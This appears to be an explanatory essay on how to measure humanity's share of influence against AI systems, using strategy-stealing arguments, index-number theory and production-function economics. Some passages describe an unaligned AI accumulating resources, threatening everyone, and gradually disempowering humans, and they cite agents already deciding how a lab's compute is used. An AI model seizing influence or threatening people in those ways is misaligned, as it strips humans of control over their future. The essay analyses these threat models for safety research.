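# Why different measures of influence disagree about how much humanity keeps

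## What a share of influence is and what it can be counted in

Suppose that some decades from now people still own nearly everything, including land, companies, power stations and data centres, but AI systems run most of the machines and make most of the decisions. Humanity would have kept nearly all of the influence over the future if we count ownership, but very little if we count decisions.

The question belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Humans can lose influence to machines gradually as well as through a sudden takeover, the more familiar fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, includes a case in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their say over where civilisation goes. That could happen without any single event to mark it, so people would have to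 measure their influence to notice the loss in time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) proposes economic, cultural and political metrics for this purpose.

An amount of influence is simpler to measure than a share, but the amount can grow while the share shrinks. The essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of an investor who starts with $100 and mistakenly hands $50 of it to a rival. The investor doubles their money every year, while the rival triples theirs. After ten years the investor has $51,200, which is about a thousand times the $50 left after the mistake but less than 2% of what the two hold between them. If both are bidding for the same land or energy, the share is the figure that matters.

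### The argument from 99 groups

According to a well-known argument in alignment, a group that holds a share of the world's resources now can expect about the same share of the long-run future. Suppose that humans, together with AI systems that work for them, hold 99% of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI (one pursuing some goal of its own) holds the other 1%. The humans split into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group copies whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence. All 100 players then have equal resources and follow the same strategy, so none can expect to do better than the rest. Each can expect about 1% of the future, which gives the human groups about 99% together. They might do better by joining forces to shut the unaligned AI down, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

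The argument does require that people can copy an unaligned AI's strategy, which is difficult because their goals are less settled. The AI knows what it wants, but most people don't yet know what they will want from the far future, so a plan that yields only paperclips is no use to them. They need *flexible influence*, meaning resources or positions that can serve many different goals later. Savings are flexible in this sense, unlike a warehouse full of paperclips. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), names the required premise. Christiano supposes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. The premise is only that such a strategy exists. He assumes it for the sake of argument and spends most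 of his post on ways it could fail. For instance, an unaligned AI might threaten to kill everyone, and people could hardly make the same threat back to something less fragile than they are. The premise also covers only influence, and whether that influence would bring a good outcome is a further question, as the commenter Wei Dai pointed out to him.

The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her setting, *n* players each choose an action, and the rules of the game divide a total of 1 among them. The game is symmetric, meaning that if players swap actions, they also swap payoffs. Taylor proves that, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total in expectation if it knows the outsiders' policy for choosing actions.

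The proof divides the coalition into *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the set of outsiders. Each group independently draws its actions from the outsiders' policy. By symmetry, the outsiders and each of these groups expect the same payoff. These *k* payoffs cannot add up to more than 1, so the outsiders expect at most 1/*k*. When *k* = 100, that is at most 1%, which gives the coalition its 99%.

The guarantee is weaker for smaller coalitions. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that in some games a coalition just short of two thirds of the players can get no more than half of the total. A coalition with less than half of the players may get almost nothing. Taylor gives a game in which everyone picks a number and the players who picked the most popular one split the prize. A bare majority can agree on a random number and take nearly all of the prize. A group can therefore lose far more by slipping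 from 51% to 49% than from 99% to 97%, so it matters a good deal whether anyone can measure its share to within a few points.

### The number the argument needs

The players counted in Taylor's theorem are all alike, but the "resources" counted in the argument about the future are not. To apply the theorem to that argument, somebody has to convert land, chips, money and votes into a single quantity, 1% of which can do the same things whoever holds it.

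That goes wrong when, for example, the unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's wealth and 60% of its computing power. The humans split into 99 groups as before, and each group gets 1% of the wealth and about 0.4% of the computing power. If the AI's strategy is to train ever better models on its chips, no group can copy it, and even all 99 together could not copy it at full scale, because they have only 40% of the computing power. The argument doesn't determine whether the human share is 99%, 40% or something in between. It works without a single measure of influence only if humans hold the same fraction of every resource that matters, or can exchange one resource for another freely enough to get there.

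This is easy to miss because the usual illustrations start with something that already has a single unit. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* imagines a hedge fund with a million dollars that loses $100,000 to a competitor and splits the rest into nine funds of $100,000 each. The same essay assumes a quantity called power, of which humanity now has 100%, but concedes near the end that power differs from one set of values to another. For example, an AI's power might grow if all the humans were dead, while humanity's would not. Taylor saw a related problem. What a player should do to gain resources depends on that player's circumstances, so an "action" in her game has to mean a way of turning one's own circumstances into a plan. She left open how anyone would copy an action of this kind.

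Christiano comes closest to giving a rule for weighing resources in a reply in the comments, where he writes that the AI people deploy would value resources using everything unaligned AIs know about which ones will help. Those might well be the best weights available, but they would be inside the AI, and only an already aligned AI would apply them on humanity's behalf. They are therefore little use to someone who wants to use humanity's share to check whether alignment has worked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* instead scores effective human agency directly, from 0 for no influence to 1 for strong influence. However, the score is relative to a "chosen assessment", and the paper acknowledges that deciding which forms of influence matter is partly a value judgement.

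Once a unit is in hand, the definition is short:

human share = *H* / (*H* + *A*)

*H* is the amount humanity holds and *A* the amount AI systems hold, in the same unit. The share excludes whatever neither side holds, such as sunlight that falls on nobody's panels. "Humanity" means all people taken together, so the share does not measure how unequally they divide *H* among themselves.

### Five things to count

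Wealth is the obvious candidate because it can be measured in money. A side's wealth is the market value of what it owns minus its debts. This leaves out anything without a price or an owner. What counts as an asset also changes. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies, adds data as a new class of asset (Singh, 2025), so a country can become richer on paper by counting something it already had.

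The larger gap is in *A*, the wealth that AI systems own. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that current law generally treats AI systems as tools or products, not as persons who can own things. That makes *A* zero and the human share of wealth 100%, however much of it machines manage. The share could stay at 100% on paper for a long time. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run and humans would own, and suggests that the owner of a successful one might rationally pay the AI a sort of salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. The books would still list those assets as the owner's.

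Compute, the capacity of chips to do calculations, has a physical unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, uses the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures theoretical capacity, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one, and a chip that picks advertisements counts as much as one that trains the next frontier model. It doesn't count human brains, so a human share of compute can only mean the share of chips on humanity's side, not the share of thinking that humans do.

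Energy (joules, or watts for the rate of use) is an appealing measure because everything runs on it, including factories and human bodies, but it doesn't capture how much anyone gets done per joule. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, a little under ten times as much, while its compute grew roughly 17-fold by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Two sides could therefore keep the same shares of the world's electricity for years while one came to do far more with its share than the other. The figures also depend on where power is measured, since a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it.

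Political authority can be counted in votes, seats, offices and vetoes. Humans hold practically all of these, and *How to Count AIs* expects them to go on voting, electing representatives and regulating AI even if A-corps grow rich. But a count of votes leaves out who writes the proposals that voters and ministers approve. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) projects a world around 2049 in which democratic forms survive but the real choices are made by the systems that generate the recommendations. If that happened, a tally of votes and offices would show no change.

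The decision share is the part of consequential decisions that humans settle themselves. Its unit is the hardest of all to define, because it depends on what makes a decision consequential and where one decision ends and the next begins. If an AI system approves a million loans under one policy, that could count as one decision or a million. The count also doesn't show where a human decision came from, so a decision scripted by an AI would still count as human if a person carried it out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then appear to carry out word for word.

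The decision share can also show a loss where there is little or none. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A taxi passenger makes none of the driver's decisions but still arrives at the address she gave.

### Whose side a data centre is on

Measuring a share of influence requires both a unit and an *attribution rule*, which determines whose side a resource counts on. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100-equivalents. People own the building and the chips, a company rents all of it, and an AI agent at the company chooses which jobs run. Requests from the company's staff and customers use 60% of the computing, and the other 40% goes to experiments that AI systems thought up and started for their own purposes.

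- Count by legal owner, and all 100,000 are on the human side. The human share is 100%.
- Count by user, and 60,000 are human and 40,000 are not. The share is 60%.
- Count by whoever decides what the chips do, and the agent has the lot. The share is zero.

These lines all describe the same building. Counting by user requires looking past the company that signed the lease. People own the tenant just as they own the landlord, so a count that stopped at the tenant would again give 100%.

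Some AI developers use chips that other companies own. SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) describes a deal under which the AI developer Anthropic rents its entire capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Across the industry, the companies that appear to matter most depend on whether compute is counted by owner or by user. When Epoch AI counts by owner, it assigns rented chips to the cloud company. On that basis, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI owns very little hardware, so it has almost no share by this count. When Epoch AI counts by user, it estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents on the same date, probably the most of the five leading developers it tracks.

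Even the "user" of a chip can be unclear. When Microsoft or Amazon runs a developer's model for outside customers, the developer may earn money from the chips running it without being able to move them to its own research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that including or excluding these chips may change the developers' totals by around 10 to 25%.

Accounting standards already distinguish between kinds of ownership and control. The draft chapters in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025) separate an asset's legal owner, who is entitled by law to its benefits, from its economic owner, who claims the benefits of using it by taking on the risks. Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions can assign them by equity share, financial control or operational control. Deloitte's *Lessee Accounting for Emissions From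 Leased Assets* explains that whether a leased building's emissions count as the tenant's own or as part of its supply chain depends on the type of lease and the approach the tenant has chosen. GHG Protocol, which writes the standard, is reconsidering these options. Its minutes (2025) report an informal working group poll that showed a majority for dropping equity share and support for keeping both forms of control. That is some precedent for giving more weight to control than to ownership. But these systems assign assets and emissions to people and organisations, and have no category for software that makes decisions.

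Such software now exists. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to research chief Koray Kavukcuoglu, AI agents control part of the lab's compute and decide which experiments to run for its next Gemini model. The lab has not disclosed how much compute they control. If we count chips by who decides what they run, some of Google's no longer count toward humanity's share, even though the people who handed them over can presumably take them back. Elon Musk reserves a similar right for SpaceX, which may reclaim the compute it rents to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. Counting only by who chooses the jobs today leaves out the right to take compute back, which is also a form of influence.

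## How the choice of prices changes the share

Even with an attribution rule, nobody can add acres to chips directly. The usual solution is to multiply each quantity by its price and add up the money. But prices vary by year and place, so the same holdings can give very different totals.

Economists call this the index-number problem. An *index number* is a single figure that summarises many unlike quantities, usually by weighting them with prices. The problem has long arisen in comparisons of living standards between years or countries. If the value of a country's output doubles, economists want to know how much of the increase comes from extra goods and how much from higher prices. If the country produces only one good, they can divide the value by the price to find the quantity. *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes* (Diewert 2026) cites a 1978 proof by Eichhorn that, with more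 than one good, no formula can always express total value as a price level that depends only on prices, multiplied by a quantity level that depends only on quantities.

### Land and compute

Suppose the world contains only two resources, land and compute. Humans start with all 100 units of land and 9 of the 10 units of compute, and AI systems hold the remaining unit of compute. Land costs 1 per unit and compute costs 2. Human holdings are worth 100 + 18 = 118 and AI holdings are worth 2, so the human share is 118/120, or about 98%.

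Some years later there are 1,000 units of compute. Humans hold 95 units of land and 300 of compute, while AI systems hold 5 and 700. Because compute has become abundant, its price has fallen to 0.2, and the price of land has risen to 20. The human share now depends on which prices we use:

| Prices | Human holdings | AI holdings | Human-to-AI ratio | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old (land 1, compute 2) | 695 | 1,405 | 0.49 | 33% |
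| New (land 20, compute 0.2) | 1,960 | 240 | 8.17 | 89% |
| Geometric mean of the two ratios | – | – | 2.01 | 67% |

The quantities are the same in every row. Humans hold 95% of the land and 30% of the compute, and their share of the total is the average of those two percentages, weighted by each resource's part of the total value. At the old prices, compute makes up 95% of the value, which pulls the human share towards 30%. At the new prices, land makes up 91%, which pulls it towards 95%. Changing the prices can move the share anywhere between 30% and 95%, but not outside that range.

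The 33% figure is the right one for someone who wants to know how the physical stock has shifted and thinks a unit of compute should still count as much as two units of land. One argument for keeping that weight is that a chip does the same calculations after its price has fallen.

The 89% measures what the two sides could buy today. If the AI systems sold all 700 units of their compute, they would get 140, enough for 7 units of land. Humans could buy all of that compute by giving up 7 units of land. This assumes that the AI systems would sell, and that such a large sale would not move the price.

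The 67% figure is a compromise for someone who has no reason to prefer one date's prices to the other's. It doesn't measure what either side could buy at either date.

The choice of prices also affects how large the decline looks. At the old prices, the human share falls from 98% to 33%. At the new prices, it falls from 99.99% to 89%. Ordinary wealth statistics, which value each year's holdings at that year's prices, would show a fall from 98% to 89%. Someone reading only those statistics could easily miss that AI systems had gone from holding a tenth of the world's compute to holding most of it.

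### What each formula holds fixed

The standard index-number formulas measure how much one party's holdings have grown. In these formulas, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the earlier and later prices, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the earlier and later quantities, and *p* · *q* is the sum of each quantity times its price.

- Laspeyres quantity index = (*p*₀ · *q*₁) / (*p*₀ · *q*₀)
- Paasche quantity index = (*p*₁ · *q*₁) / (*p*₁ · *q*₀)
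- Fisher quantity index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

The Laspeyres index holds the earlier prices fixed and lets only the quantities change. The Paasche index does the same with the later prices. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, so it depends on both sets of prices.

For the human holdings in the example, the Laspeyres index is 695/118, or about 5.9, the Paasche index is 1,960/2,002, or about 0.98, and the Fisher index is about 2.4. Humanity's holdings therefore grew almost sixfold at the old prices but shrank by 2% at the new ones. The results differ because humans gained 291 units of compute, worth 582 at the old prices but only 58 at the new ones, and lost 5 units of land, worth 5 at the old prices and 100 at the new ones.

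Diewert regards the Laspeyres and Paasche indices as equally plausible, which is a reason to average them. A geometric mean is suitable because it stays consistent when the two dates are swapped. If holdings grew by a factor of 2.4 from the earlier date to the later one, the reversed calculation gives 1/2.4. Among symmetric averages that scale in proportion to the two indices, only the geometric mean always does this.

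The Fisher index passes nearly every other test that Diewert lists, but it fails *transitivity*. This test requires that growth from 2026 to 2028 always equal growth from 2026 to 2027 multiplied by growth from 2027 to 2028.

### China and the United States

Official statistics show the same effect on a large scale. To compare two economies, statisticians have to convert their output into one currency, using the market exchange rate or *purchasing power parity* (PPP), the rate at which the two currencies buy the same goods in their own countries. In 2021, 3.99 yuan bought as much in China as a dollar bought in the United States, but a dollar cost about 6.5 yuan on the currency market.

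The PPP figures come from the International Comparison Program, which collects prices around the world every few years. For 2021, the World Bank's *ICP 2021* put China first, with 18.9% of world output, and the United States second, with 15.5%. At market exchange rates, China's share was 18.5%, according to the National Statistical Society of China's *The World Bank Released Results of International Comparison Program 2021* (2024), and the American share was about 24.5%. The American figure is US output of $23.59 trillion divided by the world total of $96.2 trillion in *Results of global international comparisons of GDP based on purchasing power parities*, from Belstat, the statistical office of Belarus.

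| Share of world output, 2021 | At PPP | At market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| China | 18.9% | 18.5% |
| United States | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| India | 7.2% | 3.2% |

China's share hardly changes because Chinese prices were about 98% of the world average. The order reverses because US prices were 158% of the world average, according to the World Bank report quoted in Conversable Economist's *International Comparisons with a PPP Metric* (2024). Multiplying the US share of 15.5% by 1.58 gives 24.5%, which accounts for the whole difference.

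Economists disagree about which figure measures power. Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, accepts PPP for comparing living standards but prefers market exchange rates for comparing influence abroad. He argues that if China and the United States are competing to put a naval base on a Pacific island, domestic prices are irrelevant because the money will be spent on the island. At market rates, the American economy is still 47% larger than China's, but at PPP, China overtook it in 2017.

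Frankel was responding to Krugman's (2026) talk at the European Central Bank, *Economic Size and Economic Power*. Krugman prefers PPP mainly because exchange rates fluctuate, and a country doesn't become much larger or smaller when its currency moves. Frankel replies that PPP figures fluctuate too. Successive price surveys changed estimates of China's output by −40%, +21%, −16% and +5%.

Frankel's example of a naval base supports using market exchange rates when both sides are bidding for the same thing. It is weaker for power that a country produces at home, since a navy that pays its sailors and shipyards in yuan gets them at Chinese prices. The same distinction applies to land and compute. A low price for compute limits how much land AI systems can get by trading it, but doesn't change how much work the compute does if they run it themselves.

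The International Monetary Fund uses both sets of weights, according to its *Statistical Appendix* (2026). It weights countries by output at market rates when it averages interest rates or exchange rates across a group, and by output at PPP for most figures about the domestic economy, such as growth.

Statisticians who use PPP still have to decide how to measure prices. The National Statistical Society of China (2024) warns that China's first place depends partly on these decisions. In construction, for example, the Asia-Pacific region uses the prices of inputs such as materials and labour, while the region that includes the United States uses the prices of finished work. The society thinks this makes China's economy look too large. A comparison of humans with AI systems could have a similar problem if, for example, statisticians valued human work by wages and AI work by the cost of electricity.

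### Why no formula is fully satisfactory

Van Veelen (2002) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem Concerning Multilateral International Comparison of Volumes* that no formula can settle these disputes if it has to meet four modest conditions. The theorem covers methods that use the prices and quantities in every country to give each country a single score for the amount it consumes. The conditions concern only how the scores rank the countries, not the distances between them.

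- *Continuity*: if one country ranks above another, a small enough change in the data leaves it there.
- *Price dependence*: prices sometimes make a difference to the ranking. Without prices, as van Veelen says, a car might count for no more than a tyre.
- *More is more*: a country that consumes more of every good than another country ranks above it.
- *Independence*: the ranking of two countries depends only on prices and quantities in those two countries.

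Van Veelen proves that with at least two goods and at least three countries, no method meets all four conditions. The proof assumes continuity, more-is-more and independence, and shows that the ranking then does not depend on prices.

1. By independence, the ranking of any two countries depends on their own data alone.
2. The ranking rule must be the same for every pair. Suppose that Chile ranked at least as high as Ghana but below Nepal, although Ghana and Nepal had identical prices and quantities. Nepal would then rank above Ghana. By continuity, it would stay above Ghana even if Ghana had slightly more of everything, which contradicts more-is-more.
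3. Since one continuous rule covers every pair, each country can have a score that depends only on its own prices and quantities.
4. Suppose that two countries had the same quantities but different prices, and that one scored lower. If the lower-scoring country had slightly more of every good, continuity would keep its score below the other's. It would then have more of everything and still rank lower, which again contradicts more-is-more. The score therefore cannot depend on prices.

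The proof needs a third country at step 2. With only two, independence holds automatically because there are no other countries to influence the ranking. The Fisher index then meets the remaining conditions. It amounts to scoring each country by the geometric mean of what its goods are worth at its own prices and at the other country's prices. The 67% in the land example comes from the same calculation, using prices from two dates instead of two countries.

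Every common method for comparing many countries fails at least one of the conditions:

| Method | How it values a country's goods | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Output at market exchange rates | At the country's own prices, converted to one currency | More is more |
| Fixed price list | At the same prices whatever happens in the market | Price dependence |
| Geary–Khamis | At average international prices calculated from all the countries | Independence |
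| GEKS | By averaging Fisher comparisons over every route between two countries | Independence and more-is-more |

Market exchange rates can fail by ranking a country below a neighbour that produces less of everything, because the first country's prices are low. A method can in principle give up continuity, but van Veelen has to invent an artificial one to show this.

The World Bank uses the GEKS method, named after Gini, Éltető, Köves and Szulc. *Aggregation Methods in International Comparisons* (Balk 2001) explains that GEKS compares two countries through each of the others in turn. To compare China with the United States, statisticians calculate the Fisher index directly, then through India, then through Brazil and so on, and take the geometric mean of the results. This restores transitivity but gives up independence. The World Bank acknowledges that changing which economies participate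 changes the comparison between any two of them.

The bank avoids methods like Geary–Khamis because they give extra weight to the relative prices of large, rich economies and so exaggerate the size of poor ones. In doing so, it judges which fault does least harm for a particular purpose, such as measuring poverty. In *Axiomatic and Economic Approaches to International Comparisons*, Diewert (1999) put ten methods for comparing many countries through a longer list of tests, and none passed them all. He wrote that economists broadly agreed on the Fisher index for comparing two countries but had no such agreement for three or more.

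### When both sides want the same things

Dowrick and Quiggin had already built an index in 1997 that van Veelen's theorem seems to rule out. It extends the Fisher index to many countries and keeps a range of its good properties. *Multilateral Indices* (Quiggin and van Veelen, 2007) traces the apparent conflict to a difference in approach. The theorem starts from axioms, while Dowrick and Quiggin start from *revealed preference*, which infers what people want from what they buy.

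According to Diewert, axiomatic approaches treat prices and quantities as independent, so a method has to work for every possible combination of the two. Economic approaches assume that people choose the best bundle they can afford, so the quantities they buy depend on the prices they face. This rules out many combinations, including some that van Veelen's proof relies on. Step 4 of the proof compares two countries with identical quantities but different relative prices. If people in both countries had the same tastes and chose freely, identical purchases would normally mean that they faced the same relative prices.

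This is a good reply where its assumptions hold, but they are demanding. Diewert himself calls the assumption that countries share a common preference function "very strong". *True Multilateral Indexes for International Comparisons of Purchasing Power and Real Income* (Neary 1997) shows that the good properties of Fisher-based methods extend to many countries only if tastes are *homothetic*, meaning that people divide their spending in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor.

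Humans and AI systems are less likely to share tastes than the people of two countries are. People need food and housing, whereas an unaligned AI might want land only for solar panels. Humans and AI systems could still be comparable if what matters is how they turn resources into influence. Diewert's approach also covers producers who share a production function, which gives the output from any combination of inputs. If a given mixture of land and compute yields the same flexible influence whoever holds it, a shared production function could take the place of shared tastes.

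The strategy-stealing assumption is already close to this claim, so using such an index as evidence for the assumption would be circular.

### Two sides over many years

The theorem does not apply to a comparison between humanity and AI systems on any one date, because there are only two parties. Both face the same market prices that day, so the Fisher index gives the share at those prices, which is 89% at the later date in the example.

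But comparing two sides at two dates involves four sets of holdings, so there is more than one way to calculate the later human share. Suppose a statistician starts from the earlier date, when human holdings were worth 59 times as much as AI holdings, and updates each side with its own Fisher index. Human holdings have grown by a factor of 2.4 and AI holdings by a factor of about 918. The new human-to-AI ratio is 59 × 2.4 / 918, or about 0.15, which makes the human share 13%, whereas the direct comparison gave 89%. Humans hold 30% of the compute and 95% of the land, so the 13% figure is also lower than their share of either resource.

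Comparisons of the United States and Europe raise a similar puzzle. According to INET's *On the US-EU Debate*, a reply to another essay by Krugman, growth rates since 2000 show the United States moving sharply ahead, while a series of PPP comparisons shows Europe keeping pace. Krugman attributes the gap partly to technology's greater weight in the American economy, which raises measured growth without raising living standards to match, and partly to the difficulty of measuring growth while technology is changing. The INET reply suggests that both explanations may be wrong. Both causes would probably be stronger in a comparison with AI systems, whose holdings are almost by definition concentrated in technology.

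Van Veelen notes that his theorem also applies if we replace countries with years. Balk has a shorter version of the argument, which adapts easily to the human share. Suppose that we measure the change in the human-to-AI ratio between any two years using only the data for those years, and that the changes over successive periods multiply to give the change over the whole period. The change from 2026 to 2027 then equals the change from 2026 to 2028 divided by the change from 2027 to 2028. Since the data for 2028 don't affect the left-hand side, they must cancel on the right. Each year therefore has a score that depends only on its own data, and the change between two years is one score divided by the other. If we also require the ratio to stay the same when nobody's holdings change, two years with the same holdings must get the same score whatever their prices, so prices have no effect on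 the ratio.

Anyone who publishes the human share year after year therefore has to accept some drawback:

- If they use each year's own prices, the share can move when nobody's holdings do. With the later holdings in the example, a change from the old prices to the new ones would raise the human share from 33% to 89%.
- If they use one price list throughout, the share moves only when holdings do, but they have to choose the list. Prices from 2026 may be a poor guide to what matters in 2060.
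- If they pool all the years, as GEKS pools countries, each new year can change the figures for earlier ones. For the four sets of holdings in the example, GEKS gives a later human share of 80%, and a third date with different prices would change that again.
- If they link each year to the next with Fisher indices, the result depends on the route. Years come in a natural order, which Balk points out is not true of countries, so there is at least an obvious route to take. It is also the route that gave 13%.

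Revisions would be especially awkward for a safety rule. Suppose governments agreed to act if the human share fell below 90%. Under a pooled method, the share for 2035 might change from 89% to 92% when the 2036 data arrived. Diewert describes a related problem for national statistics offices, most of which do not revise their consumer price indices after publication.

The human share is still meaningful even though it depends on prices. If humans hold between 97% and 99% of every resource, any positive prices give a share between 97% and 99%, so the choice of method matters little as long as it uses the same prices for both sides. If AI systems hold more of every resource than humans do, humans are behind at any positive prices. The choice of prices is a problem only when humans are well ahead in some resources and well behind in others. Comparing the human share of each resource shows how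 much the overall share can vary with prices.

The theorem also allows a fixed price list, so long as someone can defend the weights without appealing to that year's prices. In *The Choice of Index Number*, Reddy and Plener (2006) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They prove that a system of index numbers has certain desirable properties, including consistency, only if its welfare interpretation stays the same whatever data it is applied to. The equivalent for a share of influence would be to decide what a unit of land or compute can accomplish before looking up what it costs.

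## How scarcity drives value shares and quantity shares apart

The prices in the land-and-compute example were made up, but they moved as prices usually do, with compute becoming cheaper relative to land as it became more abundant. A side's *value share*, which measures its holdings in money, therefore depends on how scarce those holdings are, while its *quantity share*, which measures them in physical units such as chips or acres, does not. If a side doubles its stock of chips but the price of a chip drops by more than half, the value of that stock falls.

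### Where prices come from

A firm will rent another machine or acre if the extra output is worth more than the rent. Competition between firms therefore pushes the rent towards the *marginal product*, which is what the last unit adds to output. The marginal product usually falls as an input becomes more plentiful. As Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, someone with two hands gets little out of a third hammer.

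An asset's purchase price also depends on how long it will keep earning. At an interest rate of 5%, an acre that earns $1 a year forever is worth $20. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that GPUs, the chips behind most AI, depreciate by 30% a year. A chip that earns $1 in its first year, with earnings falling at that rate afterward, is worth only about $2.90. If all the land and all the chips earned the same income this year, land would make up seven eighths of their combined wealth. Income is easier to start with because it depends only on quantities and marginal products.

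### Two inputs and one elasticity

Suppose that all output comes from two inputs. *L* is a scarce input that humans hold, which could be land or labour, and *C* is compute. Economists often describe such an economy with a constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = (*a* · *L*^*r* + *b* · *C*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

*Y* is output, and *a* and *b* set how much each input matters. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to land, firms raise the ratio of compute to land by about σ%. Below an elasticity of one, the inputs are complements, like left and right shoes. Above one, they are substitutes. (At exactly one, the formula turns into a simpler one called Cobb–Douglas, but the result below still holds.)

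The ratio of the two incomes takes three steps:

1. Differentiating *Y* gives the marginal products, which are *a* · (*Y*/*L*)^(1/σ) for the scarce input and *b* · (*Y*/*C*)^(1/σ) for compute.
2. Each input's income is its marginal product times its quantity.
3. Dividing one income by the other cancels *Y* and leaves

compute's income / scarce input's income = (*b*/*a*) · (*C*/*L*)^(1 − 1/σ)

The 1 in the exponent comes from the quantity of compute, and the −1/σ comes from its price. If σ is below one, the price falls faster than the quantity rises, so compute's share of income shrinks as compute grows.

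In this example, both inputs start with half of the income and output starts at 1. Compute then increases by a factor of 100 while the scarce input stays the same.

| Elasticity | Price of compute relative to the scarce input | Output | Compute's income share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/10,000 of the old level | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1 | 1/100 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/10 | 30.25 | 91% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never quite reach 2, however much compute anyone builds. With 100 times as many chips, the owners of compute earn about 4% of their old income. Trammell and Patel describe the same thing happening to people who own all the oases in a desert. If they keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less from it, and everyone else benefits. At an elasticity of 2, the owners of the scarce input earn 5.5 times their old income, but their share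 drops from 50% to 9%.

The human share of income can therefore move in the opposite direction from the human share of compute. Suppose that humans hold all of the scarce input and that total compute grows 100-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the human share of compute falls from 50% to 10%, their share of income rises from 75% to 99%. If the elasticity is 2 and their share of compute rises from 10% to 20%, their share of income falls from 55% to 27%, because the scarce input, which they still hold entirely, now earns a much smaller part of total income.

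### What the elasticity has been

Most evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite estimates from about 0.3 to 0.7. If those figures applied to compute and the scarce input, a 100-fold increase in compute would leave it with between 0.002% and 12% of income. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

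Computers are a good test. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but according to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. We would expect this fall if the elasticity is below one, although most of the data predate the current boom in AI chips.

The elasticity can change as machines take over more tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, production consists of many complementary tasks, and a machine and a person are perfect substitutes within each task. Improving the machines without automating new tasks lowers capital's share, because the tasks people still do become the bottleneck. Automating more tasks raises capital's share. The historical estimates come from a period when people always had plenty of tasks left, so they don't show what happens when people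 have none.

### Full automation

Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay is about that case. They accept that capital and labour have been complements in the past, so they think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to say that accumulating wealth had always tended to widen inequality. When capital piled up, its returns fell and wages rose. In developed countries, capital's share of income has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

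They expect this to end under full automation, by which they mean that capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Robots would then stay useful as they multiplied, because they would no longer need human workers, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100%. People might still have jobs, possibly well-paid ones. The argument holds even if machines don't replace live musicians, as long as people accept the machine-made alternative enough that they don't shift most of their spending to the human version as the machine-made one gets cheaper.

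Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that capital's share can rise without reaching 100%. He finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to substitute capital for labour and raise capital's share to 60% or 70%. For labour's share to reach zero, he argues, capital and labour must be perfect substitutes, or capital must grow without limit relative to labour. Capital grows without limit only if one more machine always earns enough to cover its depreciation and reward savers for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder by making last year's machines obsolete. If machines depreciate by 30% a year and savers want a 3% return, the gross return on new machines would have to stay above 33% a year forever.

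Albrecht is right that a share can rise without reaching 100%. Even at an elasticity of 2, going from 91% to 99% takes roughly another 100-fold increase in compute. Perfect substitution doesn't bring the share to 100% by itself, though he suggests it would. In the production function above, an infinite elasticity leaves each worker with a fixed marginal product, so labour's share still shrinks only as fast as capital grows.

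His point about obsolescence is less convincing. Chips become obsolete because newer ones do the same work for less money, so a given amount of saving also buys more compute every year. The 33% hurdle applies to each dollar invested, not to each unit of compute. If the elasticity stays above one, the marginal product of compute never drops below a certain floor, so if the price keeps falling, further investment will eventually be worthwhile.

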